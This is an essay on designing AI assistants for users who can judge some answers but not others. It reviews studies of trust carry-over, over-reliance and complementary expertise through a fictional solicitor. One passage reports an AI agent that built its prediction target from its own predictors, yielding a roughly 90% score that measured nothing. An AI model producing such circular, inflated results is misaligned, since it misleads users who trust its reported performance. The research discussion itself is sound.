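# Designing AI advice for users who can check it on some tasks but not on others

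## Users who can check an AI's answers on some tasks but not on others

Many people now use one AI system both for work they know well and for work they cannot judge. For example, an English solicitor might ask an AI assistant 200 questions a month about contracts under English law, which she has practised for years, and 100 about contracts under New York law, which she has never studied. She notices when the assistant misstates an English rule, but when it misstates a New York rule, the answer is as fluent as the others and she can't tell that it is wrong. She can pay a New York specialist to answer any of these questions, but sending all 100 would be expensive.

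The solicitor and her numbers are fictional, but real users face the same difficulty. The assistant's designer has to address it, because almost everything she learns first-hand about the assistant's quality comes from its answers on English law. She will tend to judge its answers on New York law by that impression. Whether she is right to do so depends at least as much on the assistant as on her.

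### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A task is *familiar* if the user knows enough to tell whether the AI's answer is right, and *unfamiliar* if she needs help to tell. For the solicitor, English contracts are familiar and New York contracts are not.

Users who know enough to check an AI's work may still not check it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to build a model of which employees would leave their jobs, using an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step work by itself. The data had no record of who had actually left, as participants could read in the brief. Prompted once and left alone, the agent builds a stand-in for that record out of the same variables it then uses as predictors. The model therefore scores around 90% or better, but the score doesn't measure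 how well it predicts who will leave. Fifteen participants produced a model, and seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts among them missed the circularity. One expert in the study gave the agent the whole job and ran out of time before looking at the result.

The study is small, its participants rated their own expertise, and Ma and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses. It still gives the solicitor reason for caution, because she can learn about the assistant from her English questions only if she reads the answers with some care.

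The split between tasks a user can check and tasks they can't is also too simple. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of large language models (the AI behind chatbots), sorts its participants into three groups: people who can verify an answer without help, people who have some familiarity with the problem but doubt they could solve it, and people who have no idea how to solve it and depend entirely on the AI. English and New York contract law share a common-law ancestry, so the solicitor would be in the middle group for a fair number of the 100 questions. On those questions, the solicitor can mistake a well-remembered English rule for knowledge of New York law.

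### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trusting" an assistant can mean thinking well of it or acting on its answers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) calls the attitude trust and the behaviour reliance. It defines trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose, and researchers still use this definition. Whether she relies on the agent also depends on her intentions, deadlines, workload and confidence in herself.

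A user's opinion of an assistant does not always determine whether she relies on it. The solicitor may think highly of the assistant but still refer a question to the specialist because the client insists on a New York opinion, or think little of it but use its answer because the deal closes tonight. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, one designer who knew little data science reported the least comfort with delegating of all 20 participants, but she still let the agent do much of the work. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," she said. "But I need to." Participants who trusted the agent more finished more confident in their output (a rank correlation of 0.68), though graders did not find that output more complete or more valid.

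Users rely on an AI *appropriately* when they act on its right answers and not on its wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) name two ways of failing at this, over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Lee and See describe examples of both that predate chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

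A user can get good results on average and still rely on an assistant inappropriately. Suppose that 90 of the assistant's 100 New York answers are right and the solicitor acts on all 100. She does well overall, and her trust may match the assistant's accuracy exactly, but she has over-relied ten times. Raees and Papangelis treat this pattern as mere compliance, because appropriate reliance requires the user to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. The solicitor cannot do that unaided on unfamiliar tasks, so the designer has to give her another way to identify the wrong answers, or at least a reason to pay the specialist for the doubtful ones.

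Lee and See also use the term *functional specificity* for how far a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. The solicitor needs one level of trust for answers on English law and another for answers on New York law, but she has direct evidence for only one of them.

### Who knows what, and how well the pair does

When a user is competent on some tasks and needs the AI's help on others, the two have *complementary expertise*. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) studied this situation in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. They point out that earlier experiments on how people adjust their trust had used participants who were either experts on all the tasks or novices on all of them. This gap has not narrowed much. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 papers used novice participants.

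Complementary expertise describes who knows what, and it guarantees nothing about results. The hoped-for result is *complementary team performance*, in which person and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as an inequality over a set of cases with known answers:

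error of the team < min(error of the human alone, error of the AI alone)

A solicitor and an AI assistant can have complementary expertise and still get fewer answers right together than the assistant would alone. Suppose there are 200 questions on English law and 100 on New York law. The solicitor alone would get all the English questions and 50 of the New York ones right, for a score of 250. The assistant is right 90% of the time on both, so it would score 270. If she corrects its English mistakes and accepts its New York answers, the pair scores 200 + 90 = 290, which beats both. But if the 20 English mistakes she catches make her stop trusting the assistant altogether, and she answers the New York questions herself, the pair scores only 250. That is 20 fewer than the assistant alone, although their expertise is as complementary as before.

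Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, report that experiments have rarely found complementary team performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In the vast majority of cases, people assisted by a strong AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Hemmer and colleagues did obtain complementary performance in two experiments. In one, people estimated house prices using a model's suggestion and a photograph that the model did not have. They trace the potential for complementarity to differences in the information the person and the AI have and in what each can do with it. The solicitor's case mostly involves the second difference, although she will also know things about her client that never reach the assistant.

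She also cannot use this measure to guide her while she works, because she is consulting the assistant for answers she does not have. As Ferrario and colleagues observe, computing the measure requires the right answers, so it can be done only afterward.

### The recommendation and its condition

Pareek and colleagues recommend that designers have an AI first build trust by making accurate decisions in domains its users know, so that users trust it appropriately in domains they don't know. They base this on an experiment in which people were more willing to follow an AI on an unfamiliar item when it had just got a familiar one right. This effect, in which an AI's performance on familiar tasks changes users' trust or reliance on other tasks, is called *carry-over*.

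In the same passage, Pareek and colleagues warn that this habit can produce unwarranted trust or distrust if the AI's accuracy differs markedly between the two kinds of task.

The important quantity is the *accuracy gap*, the AI's accuracy on familiar tasks minus its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. If the assistant is right on 90% of English law questions and 70% of New York law questions, the gap is 20 points. The solicitor sees it get 180 of 200 English answers right, comes to trust it, and acts on 100 New York answers, 30 of which are wrong. If the two accuracy rates are reversed, she catches 60 English mistakes in a month, stops trusting the assistant, and sends all 100 New York questions to the specialist. She then pays for 100 opinions, 90 of which confirm the answer the assistant had already given her.

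The condition matters most to a designer who follows the recommendation. The designer would most naturally improve the English answers, since the solicitor can appreciate those. If the New York answers stay as they were, the gap between the two widens. Her trust rises while the number of wrong New York answers does not fall, so she acts on more of them. The improvement would then have made the product more dangerous where users cannot check it.

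For systems whose accuracy differs between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, Pareek and colleagues suggest having users work with the AI on familiar tasks where its accuracy is representative of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. They leave open whether this works better than showing people accuracy figures. They also do not quantify "markedly", and they tested only items that people knew for certain or did not know at all, not half-familiar ones. The solicitor cannot measure the gap in accuracy herself, so the designer must test for it.

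### Why the situation is common

The solicitor's difficulty is likely to last, because she usually won't find out soon which New York answers were wrong. A defective indemnity clause does no harm until the parties quarrel over it, which may take years or never happen. At 100 questions a month, she will have asked another 3,600 within three years, quite possibly of a different model. The feedback she does get is also skewed, because a wrong answer she acted on may lead to a dispute, while a right answer she rejected usually leaves no trace. Pareek and colleagues note that cues about an AI's performance are not always available in practice, and cite earlier work in which people without such cues tended to over-rely on an AI whatever its accuracy, even when given explanations.

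Mixed use is also widespread. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* classifies a random sample of work-related ChatGPT messages from US users. It finds that 21.8% concern tasks from the user's own occupation, 16.8% concern tasks from another occupation, and 61.5% concern generic work such as writing emails. Excluding generic work, 43.5% of messages concern another occupation's tasks. *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, puts the sample at more than 800,000 messages and gives the example of a small-business owner who reviews a contract independently. OpenAI presents this as an expansion of what workers can do, and it may well be. But the owner is worse placed to check the assistant than the solicitor, who can at least judge it by its answers on English law.

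It is safer to say that people ask a large share of their questions about subjects they know poorly, and ask the same system other questions about subjects they know well, than to say that they ask mostly about what they know least. The second claim is plausible, since people have less reason to ask about what they already know, but OpenAI's figures do not establish it. Excluding generic work, slightly more messages concern the user's own occupation than someone else's. But occupation is a poor measure of knowledge, because all 300 of the solicitor's questions would probably count as within her occupation, including the 100 she cannot judge.

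*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of public attitudes, found that people already trust information from large language models on difficult subjects such as health and law. How much a person used the models was the strongest predictor of trust, and regular users trusted them more on every topic. This pattern would appear if trust carried over from one topic to another, but also if people who already trust chatbots use them more. The survey's correlation does not distinguish between these explanations.

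For whoever designs the solicitor's assistant, the work runs roughly in this order:

1. Find out which tasks the users can judge and which they cannot.
2. Test the AI on both, to see whether its accuracy on familiar tasks predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.
3. Plan what users do with it first, and when they check it again later.
4. Decide what the system shows when the user cannot judge the answer, and when it suggests a specialist.
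5. Prepare for errors and for changes of model.
6. Measure whether users act on the right answers and leave the wrong ones alone.

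## How people carry trust from tasks they know to tasks they do not

The recommendation to build trust on familiar tasks depends on users carrying that trust over to unfamiliar ones. Several experiments found evidence that they do, but the effect was moderate. The experiment closest to the solicitor's situation found no sign that this carry-over helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### An AI that names shapes and animals

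Pareek and colleagues ran that experiment with 300 people recruited online. Half saw pictures of shapes and half saw pictures of animals, and a simulated AI named what was in each picture. Some of the shapes were circles, rectangles and triangles, and the researchers had invented the others, such as the "Pyrangle" and the "Tenectus", so nobody could know them beforehand. The animals were either common, such as cats and horses, or obscure, such as the markhor and the perentie. On each trial, participants looked at a picture, waited three seconds for the AI's answer, and judged whether it was accurate. Nobody told them whether they or the AI had been right.

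Participants completed three phases of ten trials each, with familiar and unfamiliar items mixed. Pareek and colleagues report that the AI was 80% accurate in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% again in the third. Before the third phase, most participants read a message from the AI responding to its errors, for example with an apology.

As the researchers intended, participants could reliably check the AI's answers only on familiar items. They judged the answer correctly on 99.7% of the familiar shapes and about 90% of the familiar animals, but on only about half of the unfamiliar items in each task. They also knew that they were guessing on the unfamiliar items, where their average confidence was between 43 and 47 out of 100, compared with 98 or 99 on the familiar ones.

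To measure carry-over, Pareek and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a participant agreed with the AI on an unfamiliar item, based on whether the AI had got the preceding familiar item right. The model allowed for differences between participants. Participants were more likely to agree after a right answer. The coefficients had magnitudes of 0.472 for shapes (standard error 0.034) and 0.576 for animals (standard error 0.064).

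These coefficients are in log-odds, so exponentiating them should give the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of agreeing rise. Pareek and colleagues report odds ratios of 1.62 for shapes and 1.56 for animals, but exponentiating their coefficients gives about 1.60 and 1.78, figures that are not in the paper. The difference is trivial for shapes, but for animals 1.78 lies outside the paper's 95% confidence interval of 1.50 to 1.64, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. The effect is moderate on any of these figures. A user who accepts half of the AI's answers on unfamiliar tasks after it gets a familiar task wrong would accept 61% to 64% after it gets one right.

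It is less clear what participants were reacting to. The model Pareek and colleagues describe has no term for phase, and the AI was usually right on the preceding familiar item in the first and third phases and usually wrong in the second. Some participants may have reacted to each familiar answer separately. Others may have formed a low opinion of the AI early in the second phase and accepted fewer of its answers from then on. Either habit would produce a coefficient like the one in the paper, and participants described both in their comments. One said he found the AI more trustworthy on an obscure animal if it had just done well on a common one, while another said his trust was gone once the AI had made mistakes on shapes he knew.

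This difference matters to the designer of the solicitor's AI tool. If users react answer by answer, a mistake about English law affects how much the solicitor trusts an answer about New York law a few minutes later, but if they form a lasting opinion of the tool, the mistake affects that trust for the rest of the month.

Participants also rated their overall trust in the AI on a seven-point scale after each phase. The average fell from 3.94 in the first phase to 3.20 in the second for shapes, and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. These drops were small given that the AI had gone from mostly right to mostly wrong. People who had trusted it more in the first phase still trusted it more in the second, so early impressions persisted even after the AI's performance got worse.

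In the third phase, people's general inclination to trust automation predicted their trust in the animal task but not in the shape task. Pareek and colleagues suggest that participants were a little less sure of the "familiar" animals than of circles and rectangles, so they relied more on their general attitude to automation. If they are right, that attitude matters most on half-familiar questions, such as many of the solicitor's.

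### Trust moved, but decisions did not visibly improve

Carrying trust over from familiar to unfamiliar items had a good chance of helping participants in this experiment, because they could detect the drop in the AI's accuracy from the familiar items. Suppose the AI's errors fell evenly on familiar and unfamiliar items. A participant who accepted every answer about an unfamiliar item in the two high-accuracy phases and rejected every one in the low-accuracy phase would have been right 80% of the time. One who accepted every answer would have been right 60% of the time. Participants were actually right on 49.8% of the unfamiliar shapes and 49.2% of the unfamiliar animals, which is about chance.

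The comparison with blind acceptance is an estimate, because the 60% figure assumes that the AI's errors were split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar items. At the stated accuracies, the AI made 12 errors in 30 trials. Accepting all its advice would have scored below 50% on the 15 unfamiliar items only if at least eight of the 12 errors had fallen on them. Pareek and colleagues also write that the AI made its "sole mistake" in the first and third phases on trial seven, but one mistake in ten trials would mean 90% accuracy, not the stated 80%.

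A score of 50% gives no evidence that people made better decisions. Pareek and colleagues describe their participants as calibrating their trust, and trust and agreement did move in the same direction as the AI's accuracy on familiar items. But on unfamiliar items this did not amount to appropriate reliance. The experiment also had no group that saw only the unfamiliar items, so it can't show whether the familiar ones made people's choices better or worse.

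People did better in an earlier experiment by Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022), which gave them feedback. Pareek and colleagues took the idea for their shape task from this work, summarised in *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise*. In the first study, participants guessed a shape's type, saw the AI's guess, made a final decision, and then learned whether they had been right. The AI's expertise ranged from completely overlapping with the person's to perfectly complementary, according to the work's abstract, Toyota Research Institute's *You Complete Me*.

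These participants could tell where the AI was an expert. They relied on it more when its expertise better complemented their own, and their performance improved. Their trust ratings did not always rise as well, so a designer who asked only about trust would have missed part of the improvement.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments differ in more than feedback. But it is consistent with the idea that people need to see results on the unfamiliar items themselves before they can rely on the AI selectively for those items. The solicitor dealing with New York law is in the same position as Pareek and colleagues' participants when they looked at a Pyrangle.

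### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Participants who watched an AI name circles and rectangles almost always knew the right answer, but experts in a real field are less reliable. When the solicitor checks an English answer against her own view, she directly observes only whether the assistant agrees with her, and agreement equals accuracy only if she is always right.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use agreement in this way. They took the idea from research on human advisers, citing a 2018 paper in which Pescetelli and Yeung found that people trust an adviser more, and are influenced more by the adviser, when the two mostly agree on questions the person feels confident about. The habit works reasonably well if the adviser's judgements are independent of the person's own, but it misleads when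 both share the same biases, because the adviser then agrees with the person's mistakes.

In Lu and Yin's first experiment, 301 people predicted whether someone who had been on a speed date would want to see the date again. They made an initial prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final one. The first 20 questions were ones on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and had mostly given the same answer. That answer was right on 14 of the questions and wrong on six. Lu and Yin then constructed three models with the same accuracy and different levels of agreement:

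| Agreement with most people | Right where most people were right (14 questions) | Right where most people were wrong (6 questions) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 0 | 70% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 70% |
| 40% | 8 | 6 | 70% |

Each participant worked with one of the three models and got no feedback. All participants then answered ten more questions that people in the pilot had felt unsure about. The three models made identical predictions on these questions, so there was no reason to rely on one more than another.

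Participants nevertheless relied more on the model that had agreed with them. Lu and Yin measured reliance by how often the final prediction matched the model's and how often people switched to the model's prediction after starting with a different one. From the lowest to the highest level of agreement, the first measure rose by about a third of a standard deviation and the second by about half. Reliance rose whether the model was right or wrong. Participants whose model had agreed with them more often also rated it as more accurate, more competent, more reliable and easier to understand.

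The bottom row of the table shows a problem for designers. The model that agreed least was right on every question that most people had confidently got wrong. People relied on this model least, even though they had the most to learn from it.

For the solicitor, this means that her view of the assistant depends partly on her own mistakes. Suppose that she is right on 190 of her 200 English questions rather than all of them, that the assistant is right on 180, and that every question has a yes-or-no answer. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy, *h* is hers, and their errors are independent, then

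agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

If a user and an assistant answer the same 200 questions, the user can estimate the assistant's accuracy from how often they agree. In this example, she gets ten questions wrong and the assistant is right on 90% of them. If they agree on 172 questions and she assumes that all her own answers are right, she will estimate the assistant's accuracy at 86%. If the assistant also makes all ten of her mistakes, they will agree on 190 questions and she will estimate its accuracy at 95%. She therefore rates the assistant higher when it repeats her errors, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases.

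Lu and Yin's participants were not experts, and predicting a stranger's romantic interest is not much like reading an indemnity clause. Participants were also often wrong on the "confident" questions, so these were not familiar tasks in the strict sense. An expert who can tell right answers from wrong ones would have less trouble. But users judge whether a task is familiar by how sure they feel, and that feeling misled the participants in this study.

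### What happens when people learn the AI's overall accuracy

In their second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin added a screen after the first 20 questions showing participants how accurate the model had been on them. The figure was either 50% or 80%, and so was agreement with most people, which made four combinations.

Once people had seen the model's accuracy figure, their reliance depended on it, and Lu and Yin no longer found a significant overall effect of agreement. Among people who learned that the model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it less seemed, if anything, to rely on it more, though the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people may doubt themselves when a model that often disagreed with them turns out to be right.

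Trust and reliance did not match here either. In the 80% condition, people still rated the model that had agreed with them as more competent and more reliable, but they did not follow its advice more.

Displaying an accuracy figure stops people from using agreement as their main guide, but in this study they carried the figure over to questions it did not cover. The figure described only the first 20 questions, on which people felt confident. On the ten that followed, the models again made identical predictions, yet people who had seen "80%" relied on them more than people who had seen "50%".

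If the solicitor's assistant displays a 90% accuracy rate from tests on English contracts, she may assume the rate also holds for New York contracts and be misled, even though the figure is correct for English ones.

### Agreement on questions people are unsure about

The solicitor will also agree and disagree with the assistant on questions where she has only a hunch. In their third experiment, with 402 people, Lu and Yin tested how much these cases affect trust. Participants got no feedback, and the models were equally accurate and designed to agree with most people equally often. Lu and Yin varied whether people felt sure or unsure on the questions where they agreed with the model, and likewise on the questions where they disagreed.

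Lu and Yin had expected two separate effects, with confident agreement raising reliance and confident disagreement lowering it. They found an interaction instead:

- When people had agreed with the model mostly on questions they felt sure about, confident disagreements reduced their reliance on it.
- When people had agreed with it mostly on questions they felt unsure about, confident disagreements made no detectable difference.

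The participants' estimates of accuracy help explain this. People whose agreements with the model came on questions they were unsure about rated the model as less accurate, but they also rated themselves as less accurate. Their reliance on the model tracked the difference between the two estimates. When someone feels sure of an answer and the model disagrees, the model seems obviously wrong, but the disagreement counts less against it if she has come to doubt her own judgement in general.

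The groups differed in how often they actually agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with it on at most eight of the 12 opening questions. The result therefore needs some caution, because choosing people by what they did after random assignment can undo some of the balance the assignment created. If the result holds, an experienced solicitor would react to a plain error on English law, while a trainee who feels unsure about everything might see the same error and keep relying on the assistant.

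Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found much weaker effects of agreement. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested within three years. In the first half of the experiment, the researchers had the AI match the participant's initial prediction on nine, five or one of ten hard cases, and in the second half they measured how much participants relied on the AI.

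Among people who never learned the outcomes, those who had agreed with the AI on five cases appeared to rely on it more than those who had agreed on one, but the researchers detected no further increase among those who had agreed on nine. Learning the outcomes had a clearer effect, reducing the share of final predictions that matched the AI's from 76% to 66% in the low-agreement group.

These results limit Lu and Yin's finding more than they contradict it. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on hard cases, where people had little reason to treat a matching answer as proof of quality. They also showed participants the AI's estimated probabilities and told them that the AI was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often the predicted events happened. In their first experiment, Lu and Yin varied agreement on questions where people felt sure, and they gave no such assurance.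 Together, the two studies suggest that agreement increases reliance mainly where users trust their own answers.

Without feedback, agreement on hard cases also made people more confident in their own predictions. Their confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale when the number of matching cases went from one to five, although their predictions on these hard cases were right only 45% of the time.

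The solicitor faces this risk on New York questions she half knows. If she has a hunch based on English law and the assistant gives the same answer, she feels surer of the answer and less inclined to pay the specialist, even though she may not think any better of the assistant. But if the assistant has also misapplied an English rule, its agreement gives her no reason to be more confident.

### One impression across several tasks

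People also carry expectations between tasks that have little to do with each other. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three tasks in random order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

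Participants carried over less than half of the difference in their estimates from one job to the next. If someone's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one job, her first estimate for the next was about three points higher (coefficient 0.296, standard error 0.043). A simpler analysis gave about four points.

Even this link may partly reflect people's general attitudes to AI rather than their experience with it. Someone who is optimistic about AI will give high estimates at the end of one job and at the start of the next, whether or not the first job affected the second estimate. Biswas and colleagues allowed for differences between participants in their main analysis, and the result held when they added AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking as controls. But they do not list general trust in automation among these controls, and it strongly predicted people's first estimates. Each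 extra point on its five-point scale went with an estimate about eight points higher.

The random order of the jobs allows a cleaner test, because chance decided whether a person had just worked with a good or a bad version of the assistant. If the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous job affected people's next estimates, personality could not explain it. But the paper is inconsistent on this point. It reports no significant effect when actual accuracy replaces people's own estimates of it in the analysis, but also reports that actual accuracy predicted the next estimate once those estimates were left out, which sounds like the same analysis. Most likely, actual accuracy affects the next estimate only through the impression it leaves, but the main text does not confirm this.

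Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between jobs as a departure from rationality. That is too strict for the solicitor. If assistants that do well on English law also tend to do well on New York law, she should raise her estimate for New York when she sees good English answers. The best straight-line rule would have her raise it by

*b* = *r* × (spread of New York accuracy ÷ spread of English accuracy)

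for each point of English accuracy, where *r* is the correlation between the two across the assistants she might be using, and each spread is a standard deviation. If *r* is zero, she should start afresh, as Biswas and colleagues assume. If *b* is 0.3, their participants' habit is about right. The mistake would be to carry over more or less than the assistant's real performance justifies, and the user has no way to work out *b* for herself.

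These participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could improve a bad starting estimate as they went along. Even then, they moved their estimates only about half as far as the evidence warranted under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The solicitor sees no correct answers on New York law, so she has no such evidence for correcting whatever expectation she brings from English law.

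Spillover may also occur between products. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which a bad experience with one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. People can therefore distrust a designer's assistant because of a bad experience with someone else's.

### Relying on AI where one knows least

Biswas and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in their own ability. They let the assistant answer more often when they expected it to be right, and less often when they felt able to answer themselves. The effect of self-confidence was most robust once the analysis accounted for participants' expectations of the assistant.

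This matters a good deal for unfamiliar tasks, where self-confidence is low by definition. In the analysis that included both factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 1.92 for expected accuracy and −1.54 for self-confidence. By a rough calculation, if the solicitor's impression of the English answers improved by ten points, her expectation for New York would rise by about three points, and her odds of relying on the assistant there by about 6%. If she felt 50 points less confident on New York law than on English law, close to the gap Pareek and colleagues measured between familiar and unfamiliar items, her odds of relying on it would more than double.

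The calculation uses numbers from different tasks and treats correlations as causes, so only the rough proportion is useful. It suggests that even if a designer got the carry-over of trust exactly right, users could still accept too many answers on unfamiliar tasks because they have no answers of their own to use instead.

None of these experiments compares the same expert's trust inside and outside her field, so they don't directly test the common suspicion that experts see through an AI's answers in their own field and then believe it on everything else. The result from Pareek and colleagues suggests the opposite, because the AI's mistakes on familiar items made people less willing to accept its answers on unfamiliar ones. But an expert could behave as the suspicion predicts without trusting the AI any more outside her field. A lawyer who thinks the AI is equally mediocre everywhere might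 overrule it on English law, which she knows, and still accept its answers on New York law because she doesn't know enough to correct them.

People also report being more careful with AI on unfamiliar material, which fits badly with the idea that they carry over trust from tasks they know. In *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), a study of how people work with generative AI, participants found the AI credible when it reworked material they had already checked, but doubted it when it supplied facts that were new to them. One participant said that on scientific facts it was "always wrong somewhere".

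Professionals who say they are willing to delegate may be, but their saying so is weak evidence. Ma and colleagues found that stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved professionals stayed in the work.

There is better evidence that people can trust one system more on some tasks than on others. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an AI agent for five everyday jobs, such as finding a payment deadline in a folder, planning a schedule and emailing a professor. The students rated their trust after each job, and the ratings varied. Trust fell furthest for the email, to 3.10 out of 5, and this was also the job where students most wanted the agent to ask before acting. Trust did not fall as far when the agent checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, though that job carried higher stakes.

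This is compatible with the spillover that Biswas and colleagues found, because a shared impression can raise or lower trust in the AI on every task while people still trust it more on some tasks than others. But Pochampally and colleagues attribute the students' caution mainly to actions that other people would see and that the students couldn't undo. That cue would not help the solicitor tell her two kinds of question apart, because an answer about a New York indemnity clause appears on the same screen as one about an English clause, and she can delete either.

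## Finding out which tasks users can judge

The designer has to find out which answers the solicitor can judge, because nothing on the screen shows this. Counting all English law as familiar because she is qualified in it puts many tasks in the wrong group, and so does asking her which questions she feels sure about.

### Job titles and experience

People with experience of the same task can differ greatly in how well they judge it. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 58 people who had already volunteered on Stall Catchers, an online project that supports Alzheimer's research. Volunteers watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or stalled. The researchers gave the 58 volunteers 40 videos without help or feedback, then grouped them by score. Nine people averaged 88%, 33 averaged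 68% and 16 averaged 51%. Half the vessels were stalled, so the lowest group, more than a quarter of the volunteers, did about as well as guessing.

The volunteers then worked with a simulated AI that was right on 75% of videos. They saw the correct answers for the first 40 videos, so that they could get used to the AI. The table gives the results for the next 40, when they didn't see the answers. Its last two columns convert the paper's rounded figures into shares of the AI's right and wrong advice.

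| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (16 people) | 51% | 67% | 77% | 64% |
| Middle (33) | 68% | 74% | 77% | 40% |
| High (9) | 88% | 88% | 91% | 20% |

The low group gained the most from the AI but was the worst at judging it. Its members agreed with wrong advice almost as often as with right advice, and would have scored 75% by accepting all of it. The high group could tell good advice from bad but gained nothing on average, though nine people are too few to say much. A designer who looked only at who benefits would therefore mistake the low group for competent judges. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review of 45 studies, also finds that expert clinicians may benefit less than non-experts, though some results are mixed.

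*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants, standing in for early-career workers, studied a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Participants' skill at getting useful output from the model, filtering it and verifying it predicted how much the model helped them, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. The experiment measured gains, which the Stall Catchers results show are different from judgement, but it is another reason not to infer ability from a CV.

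Experts can also judge advice partly by where it seems to come from. Inkpen and colleagues describe an experiment in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) in which radiologists and less specialised physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants saw it labelled as an AI's. Radiologists rated the advice lower under that label, and the other physicians did not.

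Skill is uneven within a single task too. The middle and high groups of Stall Catchers volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. Inkpen and colleagues gave different volunteers AIs that were equally accurate overall but tended to make different kinds of error. Volunteers agreed with about a third of the wrong advice from an AI that tended to call flowing vessels stalled, and with about half from one that tended to miss stalls. The solicitor may likewise notice more readily when an assistant reports a nonexistent problem with an English clause than when it overlooks a real one.

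### Feeling sure

Users' confidence is a better guide to which tasks they can judge than their job title, because it at least varies from question to question, but people who do badly often don't know it. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI got four of every six questions right. After the first six, participants estimated how many they had got right.

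Of the 249 people, 101 overestimated their score, including 73% of the lowest-scoring quarter and 11% of the highest-scoring quarter. When the AI disagreed with them, the overestimators switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had estimated their score correctly. The overestimators also ended up less accurate, at 45% compared with 61%.

He and colleagues conclude that overestimating their own performance leads people to rely too little on AI. That may well be so, but part of the result comes from the study's design. They classed people by estimated score minus actual score. If everyone had guessed four, everyone who scored below four would have counted as an overestimator, regardless of how well they could judge themselves. And because the AI was usually right, people who refused to switch to its answer tended to score lower, which made them more likely to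 be classed as overestimators. Refusing advice could therefore have caused the measured overestimation as easily as the reverse.

A similar problem affects their test of a remedy. Some participants got a short tutorial of four questions, with the correct answers and explanations of their mistakes. Their estimates of their own scores improved. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated their scores, which was not a significant change, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated them. He and colleagues suggest that the latter group began to overestimate themselves, or lost trust in the AI after seeing it err. But people who do unusually well on six questions tend to do worse on the next six even without a tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial did not significantly change accuracy on the second set. The safest conclusion is that correcting people's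 opinion of themselves does not reliably improve how they use advice.

Inkpen and colleagues similarly found that volunteers whose accuracy fell with the AI's help rated their own performance at 3.55 out of 5 and the AI's at 3.09, though the difference was not significant. Those who improved rated themselves at 2.87 and the AI at 3.43. The volunteers gave these ratings afterwards, so the ratings can't show whether the opinion or the behaviour came first.

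### Sorting tasks into four groups

He and colleagues asked for estimates after people had seen the AI's advice, so the answers mix a person's view of her own ability with her view of the AI's. A designer should ask beforehand. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, did this with laypeople who were screening pictures of skin for cancer. Each participant recorded an answer and a level of confidence before the AI's suggestion appeared. For the solicitor, the whole procedure has four steps:

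1. Sample real questions from her past work on both English and New York law.
2. Have her answer them without the AI or any feedback, and state how sure she is of each answer.
3. Have a specialist in each system of law score her answers and her reasons, without seeing how confident she was.
4. Fix a cut-off for "confident", say 80% sure, before looking at the scores, and sort the questions by whether she was confident and whether she was right.

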